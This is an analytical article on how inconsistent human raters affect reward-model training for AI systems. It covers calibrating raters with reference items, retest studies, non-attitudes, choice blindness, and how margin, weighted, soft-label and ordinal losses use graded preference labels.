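King and colleagues assume that a person uses the scale consistently within a single survey question, but they allow scale use to differ between questions, so they write separate vignettes for each topic. Benjamin and colleagues provide some evidence that scale use is partly consistent across topics. People who gave higher numbers to circles and other calibration items also tended to give higher numbers on questions about their own well-being, and people who spread their answers widely on one also did so on the other. The researchers estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are general and the rest are specific to the topic.

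Suppose severity varies equally in ratings of sentences and ratings of AI answers, and three fifths of its variance is common to both. If the developer subtracts a rater's full severity on sentences, the correction removes the common part but leaves the two fifths specific to AI answers and adds the two fifths specific to sentences. The remaining variance is 80% of what it was before. Subtracting only 60% of the severity would leave 64%. If less than half of the variance were common, subtracting the full severity would make the ratings less comparable than before.

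These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume the developer knows each rater's severity on sentences exactly. Benjamin and colleagues also used the same slider and labels across topics, whereas a scale for sentences may run from "unnatural" to "natural" and one for answers from "useless" to "perfect".

Differences in how raters use a scale can also vary along the scale. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, many demographic groups gave similar ratings to items averaging near 70 out of 100 but diverged on items averaging near 55. A rater's severity on middling sentences may therefore poorly predict how they rate AI answers, which are often near the top of the scale.

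For preference labels, severity matters less than stretch. If a rater takes one point off every answer, the difference between two answers stays the same. But when raters choose between "slightly better" and "significantly better", one may need a larger difference than another before choosing the stronger label. To measure this habit with sentences, a developer would have to show raters pairs, such as a level A sentence with one at level B or D, and ask how much better the first is. These measurements may stay useful for some time, because stretch is more stable than shift. When Benjamin and colleagues retested people, typically after seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in stretch had persisted, compared with about half of the variation in shift. However, they measured stretch from ratings of single items, so that measure may not predict how people label differences.

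Ratings of reference sentences also don't show what raters value in an answer. A rater who likes long explanations and one who likes short ones may rate the sentences identically but still disagree about the explanations. A correction for scale use should preserve that disagreement. Benjamin and colleagues point out that standardizing each person's ratings mixes differences in scale use with real differences in what people are reporting, so it doesn't reliably preserve the disagreement.

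None of these researchers had the same people rate both reference sentences and AI answers, so their work doesn't directly test whether the correction transfers from one to the other. A developer could test this cheaply by having, for example, 50 raters score the same 25 reference sentences and 40 AI answers. Because everyone would score the same answers, the developer could calculate each rater's severity on the answers directly and check how well their severity on the sentences predicts it. The developer should then try the correction on other answers to see whether raters' scores are closer together with it than without it.

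### Reference items made of AI answers

Copying the linguists' procedure avoids the problem of transfer, because raters judge reference items of the same type as the rest of their work. Researchers at Meta have already done this for machine translation. In *Consistent Human Evaluation*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) added a calibration method so they could compare translation quality across up to 14 language pairs, because raters expect different levels of quality from different pairs. According to Slator's *Meta Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, the researchers choose translations that cover a wide range of quality and that earlier raters scored consistently. Every new rater scores this fixed set as well as the actual task, and the researchers use each rater's average on the set to adjust that person's other scores.

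Adjusting by the average corrects a rater's severity but not their stretch. In the example with two raters, rater 1 averages 5 on the reference items and rater 2 averages 3.4, so the researcher would add 1.6 to all of rater 2's ratings. The two raters' averages would then match, but levels B and C would still be two points apart for rater 2 and one point apart for rater 1.

To build a similar set for explanations of tax rules, a developer could collect 60 candidate answers, about the number of English sentences Featherston tested. If about 13 people rated each answer, which was enough for sentences in Langsford and colleagues' data, the 780 ratings would take 65 hours at five minutes each. This is feasible for one type of task but hard to repeat for hundreds. The developer would also have to replace reference answers when the tax rules change, or when models improve so much that all the old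 answers are worse than the new ones.

A developer who keeps only the answers on which people agree would also tend to discard very short and very long ones, because Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about length and level of detail. The remaining set may be good for measuring severity but unrepresentative of the answers that raters usually see. Featherston wondered whether linguists could define reference levels in more than one dimension, as phoneticians do for vowels. For AI answers, this would mean separate reference sets for accuracy, clarity and perhaps length. Raters might agree that an answer is very detailed even if half of them dislike it for that reason.

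The developer should also vary the order of the answers between raters, because a very bad reference answer might lower the scores of the answers after it. Knowles and Lo found that raters gave the same translated sentence a slightly lower score after seeing deliberately damaged sentences earlier in the same document.

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, by Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment that used a different type of "anchor" for judging AI-generated images. Six professional raters judged images for 30 prompts that called for a particular landmark, artistic style or named thing, such as a product. They first answered yes-or-no questions without any help. Then they saw three real examples of the landmark or style next to the generated image, and in a further version they also rated the similarity on a graded scale.

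| Method | Agreement (95% interval) | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, no examples | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.68) | 63% |
| Yes or no, with examples | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.66) | 2.5% |
| Graded rating, with examples | 0.64 (0.54 to 0.72) | low |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The intervals overlap, so the improvement in agreement is uncertain, but "unsure" answers clearly fell. However, these examples don't calibrate a scale, because they show a rater what the landmark looks like but not how similar an image must be to deserve a 3. Similarly, showing raters the tax rule would help those who can't otherwise check a tax explanation, but it wouldn't make a severe rater lenient.

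Eldesokey and colleagues got larger improvements by asking raters to point to faults. When people rated visual defects from 1 to 5, their agreement was 0.39, but when they marked the defective areas with a brush, it rose to 0.82. For text inside images, agreement was 0.89 when raters marked each word as right or wrong, compared with 0.81 when they gave a graded rating. Raters could similarly mark every wrong number or date in a tax explanation. If they did, a developer may not need reference items for accuracy, though someone would still have to decide how much worse a wrong deadline is than a small rounding error.

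A separate set of reference items for each task makes raters comparable within that task, but it doesn't give the tasks a common unit. A developer who trains one model for several tasks still has to find out how much a step from level C to level B is worth in each task.

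## Testing whether a rater would give the same answer again

Reference items show how a rater uses a scale, but not whether the rater would give the same answer next week. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of this with preference labels. Participants compared two AI answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored notes about the participant. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

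| First judgment | Pairs | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

A mismatch could mean that the rater answered "about the same" the second time, rather than reversing their preference. But a 68% match rate is low for pairs that the researchers selected for their large differences. Suppose each rater has a usual preference in every pair and follows it 80% of the time. Two judgments then match if both follow the usual preference (64%) or neither does (4%), for a total of 68%. By this rough model, one label in five contradicts what the same person would usually say.

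Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, but with so few pairs from ten people, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers still decided to train and test their reward model on strong preferences only, which left 291 of 673.

Other retests give mixed results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5 and later scored some pairs again with the answers in the opposite order. No score moved by more than one point. This standard is lenient, since two random scores on this scale are that close 52% of the time. Still, a rater who answered at random would soon have failed it. Although each rater's scores were fairly stable, the raters agreed only moderately with each other, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.69.

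In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective texts were and later rated 250 of them again. The correlation between first and second ratings was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. In the second round, they agreed more with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier ratings. But their first ratings of some of the 250 texts had been more than 50 points apart. Gaps that wide are often partly due to chance, so the second ratings would tend to be closer together anyway.

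### Why averages can be steady when single ratings are not

Langsford and colleagues found that the average ratings of sentences hardly changed when people rated them again, but individual ratings may still have changed.

Suppose 40% of the variance in single ratings comes from real differences between the items. The other 60% comes from everything that changes from one rating to the next, such as the rater's attention or, if the ratings come from different people, their tastes. When a researcher averages n ratings of each item, the 40% stays, because it is the same in every rating. The 60% shrinks to 60%/n, because independent errors partly cancel. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

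| Ratings per item | Variance from items | Variance from errors | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 40 | 4.6 | 0.90 |

If ρ is the reliability of a single rating, the general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A linguist with 13 ratings per sentence can trust the averages, but each rating still has a reliability of 0.40. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion-labeled texts in 28 languages, makes the same distinction. The reliability of pooled labels tends to rise with the number of annotations, while agreement between annotators doesn't depend on it.

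Preference datasets usually belong in the first row of the table, because developers typically collect only one comparison per pair. If the raters in the ChatGPT experiment really follow their usual preference 80% of the time, the majority of three judgments by the same person would follow it about 90% of the time, but a dataset with one label per pair has no repeated judgments to combine.

Training a reward model also averages out some of the noise in the labels. If thousands of pairs contrast a polite answer with a rude one, the model can learn that people prefer politeness even if many individual labels are wrong. Averaging helps less with features specific to one pair, such as a wrong filing deadline in an explanation of a tax rule.

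The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that errors are independent. If all raters become more lenient as they work, averaging ratings from more of them won't remove the shift.

### Ratings that move during a session

Sentence ratings do shift in this way. In the three experiments of *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, 48 people each rated 372 sentences from 1 to 7, in six blocks. Every block contained sentences from the five levels of Gerbrich and colleagues and from a new level F, which consisted of nonsense such as "The ink was for spilled." The remaining sentences were complicated questions such as "The housekeeper forgot what who had dropped during the party." Nobody rated the same sentence twice, so any change in ratings applied to a kind of sentence rather than to one familiar example.

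The table gives the significant changes from the first block to the average of the later ones:

| Level | German | English, online | English, in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | none |
| B | none | none | +0.40 |
| C | +0.59 | +0.46 | +0.34 |
| D | none | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| E | +0.37 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| F | none | none | none |

Ratings of middling sentences rose by about half a point early in the session, then leveled off well below the top of the scale. Ratings of the complicated questions in the middle range mostly rose too, although these questions share no obvious grammatical property with the other sentences. Level E is probably a special case. Raters first rated it about the same as level F, and seem to have raised it once they noticed that F was worse.

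The cause is uncertain. Raters may need practice before they settle on what a 4 means, or they may start to reuse the score they gave to earlier sentences of the same kind. Neither explains why the ratings go up rather than down. People may also come to like what they have seen more often.

Half a point is small compared with the random variation in one person's ratings, but it can matter when comparing two systems. If everyone rates system 1's answers before system 2's, and the answers are middling, system 2 could score half a point higher only because its answers came later. Randomizing the order for each rater prevents this. Subtracting half a point from all later ratings would not, because ratings of the best sentences didn't rise. For the same reason, a researcher who repeats only the best reference items would miss the drift.

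Ratings also depend on what people read just before an item. After a passage of text, ratings move toward the middle of the scale, and Lappin describes two causes that Lau and colleagues proposed in 2020. One is that the passage drains attention. The other is that a relevant passage helps readers make sense of a faulty sentence, so bad sentences rise more after a relevant passage than after an irrelevant one, and good sentences fall less. A later analysis found that the effect isn't just regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again.

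The effect nearly disappeared when Jang and colleagues showed people a picture instead of a passage, perhaps because a picture is easier to ignore. Raters of AI answers usually read text, so a fair retest shows them each answer in the same context both times. If a rater first sees an answer at the end of a long conversation and later sees it alone, the rating may change because of the conversation and not because the rater's opinion is unsettled.

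### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many preference labels may have no opinion behind them, in which case a rater's wavering is not error around a usual opinion. They draw on a study published in 1964, in which people answered the same political questions more than once and, on some issues, gave close to random answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

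A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the moment. When a user asked an AI whether Kanye West is a good role model, the AI gave a neutral answer. One rater scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The difference matters for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who would prefer answer A in 75% of the situations in which someone might ask has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. A rater with a non-attitude has no preference, so asking more often wouldn't reveal one.

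Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. A question about the weather in Seattle illustrated a score of 0, and a request for help with child trafficking illustrated a score of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

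| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Nobody rated a PluriHarms prompt twice, so these figures don't show how often people change their minds about the same prompt. They compare ratings of similar prompts, which may differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. The 673 pairs of ratings in the table come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be worse than the other in four of the seven, which account for 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings.

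The PRISM figures have a similar problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had practically identical answers, and two different answers to one prompt can deserve different scores. The sample size is also unclear, because a robustness check with the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't clearly explain why this count is so much larger than 683.

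The three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent are more informative:

| Subject of both prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The averages for the two app prompts are almost the same, but more than a fifth of the raters scored the prompts over 30 points apart. The averages alone would make these ratings look very stable. One rater gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The averages for those prompts also differ, so the wording seems to have moved many raters in the same direction.

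Even these prompts aren't perfectly equivalent. One of the app prompts asks how a researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps, and a careful rater could see a difference in harm. Also, nobody rated an unchanged prompt twice, so it is impossible to tell how many of these people reacted to the wording and how many would have rated the same prompt differently a second time.

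### The greeting and the 44 cases

PRISM contains some exact repeats, where a person scored the same answer by the same model to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the person's scores were at least 15 points apart. In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello", the AI replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and one rater scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions.

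Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
| Confusion about the task or careless reading | 4 | 9% |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 2% |

The 57% in the first row is a share of cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so it isn't the share of all preference labels that are non-attitudes. The researchers don't report how many exact repeats got consistent scores, and they acknowledge that the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

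The categories also depend on how the researchers read each case. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up as non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that their categories capture something real. But they had classified cases as non-attitudes partly because they judged that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content, so this result largely follows from their method. The rater of the greeting may have had a reason for each score, since a cheerful "How can I help you today?" is a fine way to start a conversation but would irritate someone who has already explained the problem.

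Still, no developer would want to train on a label that could equally well have been 10 or 100, whatever the reason.

### What the 18.6% measures

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They define "inconsistent" differently here. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much that person's ratings varied over random sets of prompts. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing ones.

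But some prompts within a theme are more harmful than others. A rater who judged each prompt exactly by its harmfulness and ignored its theme could easily get a ratio near 1, while a rater who gave every prompt about self-harm a 90 would look very consistent.

This may help explain another of their findings, that raters with low ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than raters with high ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. Another possible explanation is that strict raters rate everything in a dangerous theme near the top of the scale, which leaves their ratings little room to vary.

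The researchers simulated panels of five to see how the choice of raters affects verdicts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of low-ratio raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of high-ratio raters reversed it on 11. These add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine both comparisons. Filtering out the high-ratio raters would reverse only 17 verdicts, or 11%.

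Reversals also happen more easily here than in most datasets, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts. They meant about 84% to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can move the average across the line between harmless and harmful. The result shows that the choice of raters matters for borderline cases, but it doesn't establish that the excluded raters had no real preferences.

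### Objections and replies

Inattention, the most obvious explanation, is unlikely to account for every case in which raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content and wording of the prompt. However, a rater can pass an attention check and still rush through some prompts, such as a greeting.

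Another objection is that better statistical models can account for the inconsistency as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that its causes need different remedies. They say a developer should drop non-attitudes, but should ask a better question if raters construct their preferences from whatever stands out. This is a good reply, and it fits the different remedies for a label of "slightly better". They also argue that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise because it leans toward permissive judgments, but that argument depends on the questionable ratio.

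Errors caused by the wording won't average out, even in a large dataset, if the wording pushes most people in the same direction, as it may have done with the reactor prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it possible that human labels will matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, but note that developers still rely on human judgments for safety training, personalization and evaluation.

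They agree that it is still unknown how widespread the problem is, and whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### Missing a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone else reverses their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some choices, participants saw their chosen answer on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the other answer, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

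Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Earlier experiments had found this effect, called choice blindness, when people chose between photographs of faces. One participant had picked an answer that connects the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

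The justifications give a less dramatic picture than the 91%:

| Content of the justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the chosen answer | 9% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In over a third of cases, people looking at the answer they had rejected gave reasons that fit their original choice. They had apparently kept some memory of what they preferred and why. They clearly defended the rejected answer in only about a fifth of cases.

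Missing a swap doesn't show that a person would choose differently if asked again, because the participants never compared the two answers a second time. They saw one answer and a false statement about their earlier choice. Someone can forget a choice within seconds and still make the same choice every time. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and blamed a faulty website or their own misclick. In a questionnaire afterwards, several people who had never objected described the manipulation.

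Earlier experiments did find that people who had unknowingly defended a face they hadn't chosen were more likely to prefer it afterwards. This shows that a false report can change a preference, but it doesn't show that preferences change without one. Wu leaves the stability of repeated choices to future work. The natural next step would be to show people both answers again after swapped and unswapped trials.

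The swap also happened after the participant chose, so it would not have corrupted the recorded label. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't treat a fluent written justification as proof of a firm preference.

Wu also told 15 language models that they had picked the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this claim, but one did so a third of the time. Some models detected the error mainly because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, had given its choice without reasons, the share of false reports it accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models accepted false reports more often when their original choice disagreed with the human label. Wu treats such choices as weak preferences.

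### Errors in close pairs and clear pairs

If raters are least stable on close pairs, the effect on training depends on how much those pairs matter. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset after reversing some of the labels, and checked how often each model disagreed with one trained on the original labels. These are the results for the smaller of two reward models:

| Labels reversed | Test pairs with a different preference |
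|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing half of the labels at random leaves no information in them. Reversing the closest 30% did nearly as much damage, but reversing the clearest 30% left most of the signal intact. Wu found the same contrast with a larger model.

This is a good reason to care about close pairs, but real raters would probably do less harm. Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, which teaches the model the opposite of people's finer preferences. Raters who couldn't decide would get about half of those pairs wrong, reversing about 15% of all labels in no consistent direction. This would weaken what the model learns about those preferences but not reverse it.

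### A small set of checks

A developer can test for these problems by adding a few items to each rater's normal work:

1. **Repeat some pairs unchanged.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. If most raters change their minds about the same pair, it is probably close or hard to judge. If one rater changes on many pairs that others find easy, that person may be careless or may have no preference.
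2. **Repeat other pairs with the two answers in the opposite order.** A rater who fails here but not on unchanged pairs is choosing by position.
3. **Reword some prompts without changing what they ask.** If answers change more often than on unchanged repeats, the wording is affecting the judgment, or the new version isn't really equivalent. Even a small addition can break the equivalence. "Is this accurate and complete?" asks for more than "Is this accurate?"
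4. **Spread reference items over the session.** If a rater's scores for all of them fall, the rater has become more severe. If only the middling ones rise, the cause is probably repeated exposure. If the reference items stay steady while the scores for other answers waver, the problem is more likely to lie in those answers than in the rater's use of the scale.

The first two checks need separate pairs, because together they distinguish habits that either one alone would confuse:

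| How the rater chooses | Same choice, same order | Same choice, opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| By a firm preference | 100% | 100% |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always the answer on the left | 100% | 0% |
| Always the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

Retesting adds a modest cost. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 10,000 judgments cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Rewording takes more work, because someone has to write the new versions and check that they mean the same thing. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that retesting may also make raters careless or lead them to relax their standards as they tire.

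The developer shouldn't exclude a rater over a few changed answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even with 20, a rater who tosses a coin has about a 13% chance of matching 13 or more of their earlier choices. The developer needs far fewer repeats per person to estimate how stable the labels are overall, because they can pool all raters' repeats.

To catch raters who always pick the longer answer, the developer also has to include pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

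## Training a reward model on graded labels

A developer with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" has to decide how to use the strength of each preference in training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to keep only which answer won, and no method of using the strength has become standard. The main options are to use the strength to set a margin, a weight, or a soft label, or to have the reward model learn thresholds along with its scores.

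### Two scales for preference strength

For Llama 2, a language model from Meta, raters wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. *Llama 2* (2023) lists the options as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The last option doesn't show whether the difference was small or the rater was unsure. As Meta's models improved, raters more often had to compare two good answers, and the share of comparisons given this least informative label rose sharply.

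In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) added preference labels to Nvidia's HelpSteer2 ratings. Raters judged one response in each pair "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, scored from 1 to 3 in one direction and from −1 to −3 in the other. The researchers left out a tie option so that raters would look harder for small differences. Three to five people labeled each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three labels were more than two points apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero.

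Agreement between raters, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after this cleaning. But keeping the three most similar labels and dropping the pairs with the widest spreads raises agreement even among raters who answer at random. The rules also remove every pair on which the three raters chose different winners. Labels on both sides of zero that are at most two points apart can only be −1 and 1, and their average rounds to zero. The reward model therefore trains on pairs that look unanimous, although a fourth or fifth rater may have disagreed.

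### Margin, weight and soft label

Suppose a rater marks explanation A of a tax rule as "significantly better" than explanation B, and the reward model currently scores A one point higher. Call this difference d, and let F(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) be the Bradley-Terry chance that a rater prefers A, which is 73% here. Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives the recorded choice a higher probability. The plain loss ignores the strength:

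plain loss = −log F(d)

For d = 1, this is 0.313.

Meta subtracted a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

margin loss = −log F(d − m)

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four labels, and also smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the preferred response A scores one point above B, a margin of 3 gives a loss of 2.127, the same as if A scored two points below B with no margin.

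Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by a weight w of 3, 2 or 1:

weighted loss = −w log F(d)

With a weight of 3, the loss is 0.940. This has the same effect as giving the model three copies of the pair.

A soft label treats the strength as a probability p that A is better:

soft-label loss = −p log F(d) − (1 − p) log F(−d)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a 2024 report on Apple's language models and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values for four levels. With a value of 0.95, the loss is 0.95 × 0.313 + 0.05 × 1.313 = 0.363.

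The size of a loss doesn't show what it does to the scores. That depends on how fast the loss falls as d grows, which is the force with which the pair pushes the two scores apart:

| Method, for "significantly better" | Loss at d = 1 | Push at d = 1 | Push at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Weight of 3 | 0.940 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.363 | 0.22 | −0.003 |

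At d = 3, training on the soft label has begun to reduce the difference between the scores, because the soft-label loss is lowest where F(d) = p, or equivalently d = log(p/(1 − p)). A soft label of 0.95 therefore moves the difference toward 2.94, and one of 0.65 moves it toward 0.62. The plain, margin and weighted losses have no such minimum and keep falling as the difference grows, even for "slightly better".

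A low weight suits an unreliable label, and a soft label near 0.5 suits a small difference between two responses. If the reward model already scores the preferred response 1 point higher (d = 1), training on a "negligibly better" label of 0.65 moves the two scores closer together, while training with a margin of 0 moves them further apart.

In practice, contradictory labels stop the scores from separating forever. Suppose that in many similar pairs, raters prefer the same kind of answer 80% of the time, and everyone marks the same strength. The losses then settle at these differences:

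| Method | Difference in score | Implied chance of the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.39 | 80% |
| Weight of 3 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Margin of 3 | 4.10 | 98% |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 1.21 | 77% |
| Soft label of 0.65 | 0.36 | 59% |

The weight makes no difference here because it is the same for every pair. It matters only when strong and weak labels conflict. The margin makes the reward model overconfident, so the model predicts near-unanimity where a fifth of raters disagree. The soft label makes the model underconfident because it counts the doubt twice, once in the label and once in the disagreement between raters.

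*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives soft labels a theoretical basis under an assumption it calls the wisdom of the crowd: individual labels may be off, but their average must match the true chance that a person prefers the first answer. The assumption fails in the example above, where labeling each person's preferred answer 0.65 gives the first answer an average of 59% instead of 80%. When the assumption holds, finer labels help. In the paper's experiments, reward models were more accurate with five levels than with three, and with three than with two, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

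### What margins and weights achieved

Meta tested the margins on its reward model for helpfulness. The table shows how often the model gave the higher score to the answer that the rater preferred:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
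| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain is about half a point on average and one and a half points on the clearest pairs. The margins also pushed scores toward two extremes, as the example with 80% agreement would suggest. Meta noted that this could cause problems in reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to changes in how scores are spread. Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models because the benefit had shrunk as the amount of data grew (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) likewise reports only a slight improvement from a margin on ambiguous pairs, and no improvement from soft labels in telling similar answers apart.

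Wang and colleagues got better results with weights. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score:

| Loss | Trained on preferences only | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss scored highest both times, but only by about a point. The researchers also used RewardBench itself to choose which version of each model to report, which favors lucky runs. When they trained language models directly on the preferences with DPO, the three losses scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with margins of error of nearly three points.

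A margin gives a large loss even when the model ranks the answers correctly, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this can drive the model away from correct predictions. But training on such a pair widens the gap in the correct direction, so the pair can't reverse its own ranking. A more likely problem is that the margin trains the model almost as hard on correct rankings as on mistakes. For a "much better" label, the size of the gradient is 0.88 when the right answer is one point ahead and 0.98 when it is one point behind. With the weighted loss, the sizes are 0.81 and 2.19, so training concentrates on the mistake.

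Wang and colleagues also expect weights to make training more robust, because raters make more errors on slight preferences. This fits the retest with ChatGPT users, where slight preferences seemed less stable. But with weights, the model learns less from close pairs, which become more common as the answers improve.

### Ratings compared with preferences

The HelpSteer2 raters scored both answers from 1 to 5 before choosing between them, so Wang and colleagues could compare the ratings with the preferences. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference. When two answers had the same rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of pairs.

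Bansal and colleagues found much weaker agreement between ratings and choices, but they had different people do each. Here, the same people rated and chose on one form with both answers in view, and someone who has just given the first answer a 4 and the second a 2 will rarely choose the second. The averaging also removed much of the noise. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that people who rate answers separately would reach the same results.

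Ratings and preferences were about equally useful for training. A reward model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for the best model trained on preferences alone. Combining the two gave a score of 93.7, so each kind of label seems to contain information that the other lacks.

Subtracting one rating from another was a poor substitute for asking people to choose. Wang and colleagues converted ratings into preferences this way and used them to further train the model that had scored 93.0, and its score fell to 92.9. The effect on finished language models was larger. On AlpacaEval, another automatic benchmark, a model trained on people's actual choices scored 40.4, while one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6.

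Ratings also give the reward model an absolute scale. Its scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best preference-trained model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

### Learning where "slightly better" begins

Margins, weights and soft labels all require the developer to pick numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead have the reward model learn from the data where one label ends and the next begins. They adapt ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which works as follows:

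1. The reward model scores both answers and takes the difference d.
2. The rater perceives this difference with some random error, which follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model.
3. Thresholds divide the line of possible differences into intervals, one for each label.
4. The rater gives the label whose interval contains the perceived difference.

The chance of a label is then

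P(label) = F(upper threshold − d) − F(lower threshold − d)

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images at −0.5, −1.5 and −3, and "negligibly better / unsure" covers the middle. If A is one point ahead, the chances are:

| Label | Interval | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | above 3 | 11.9% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
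| Negligibly better / unsure | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
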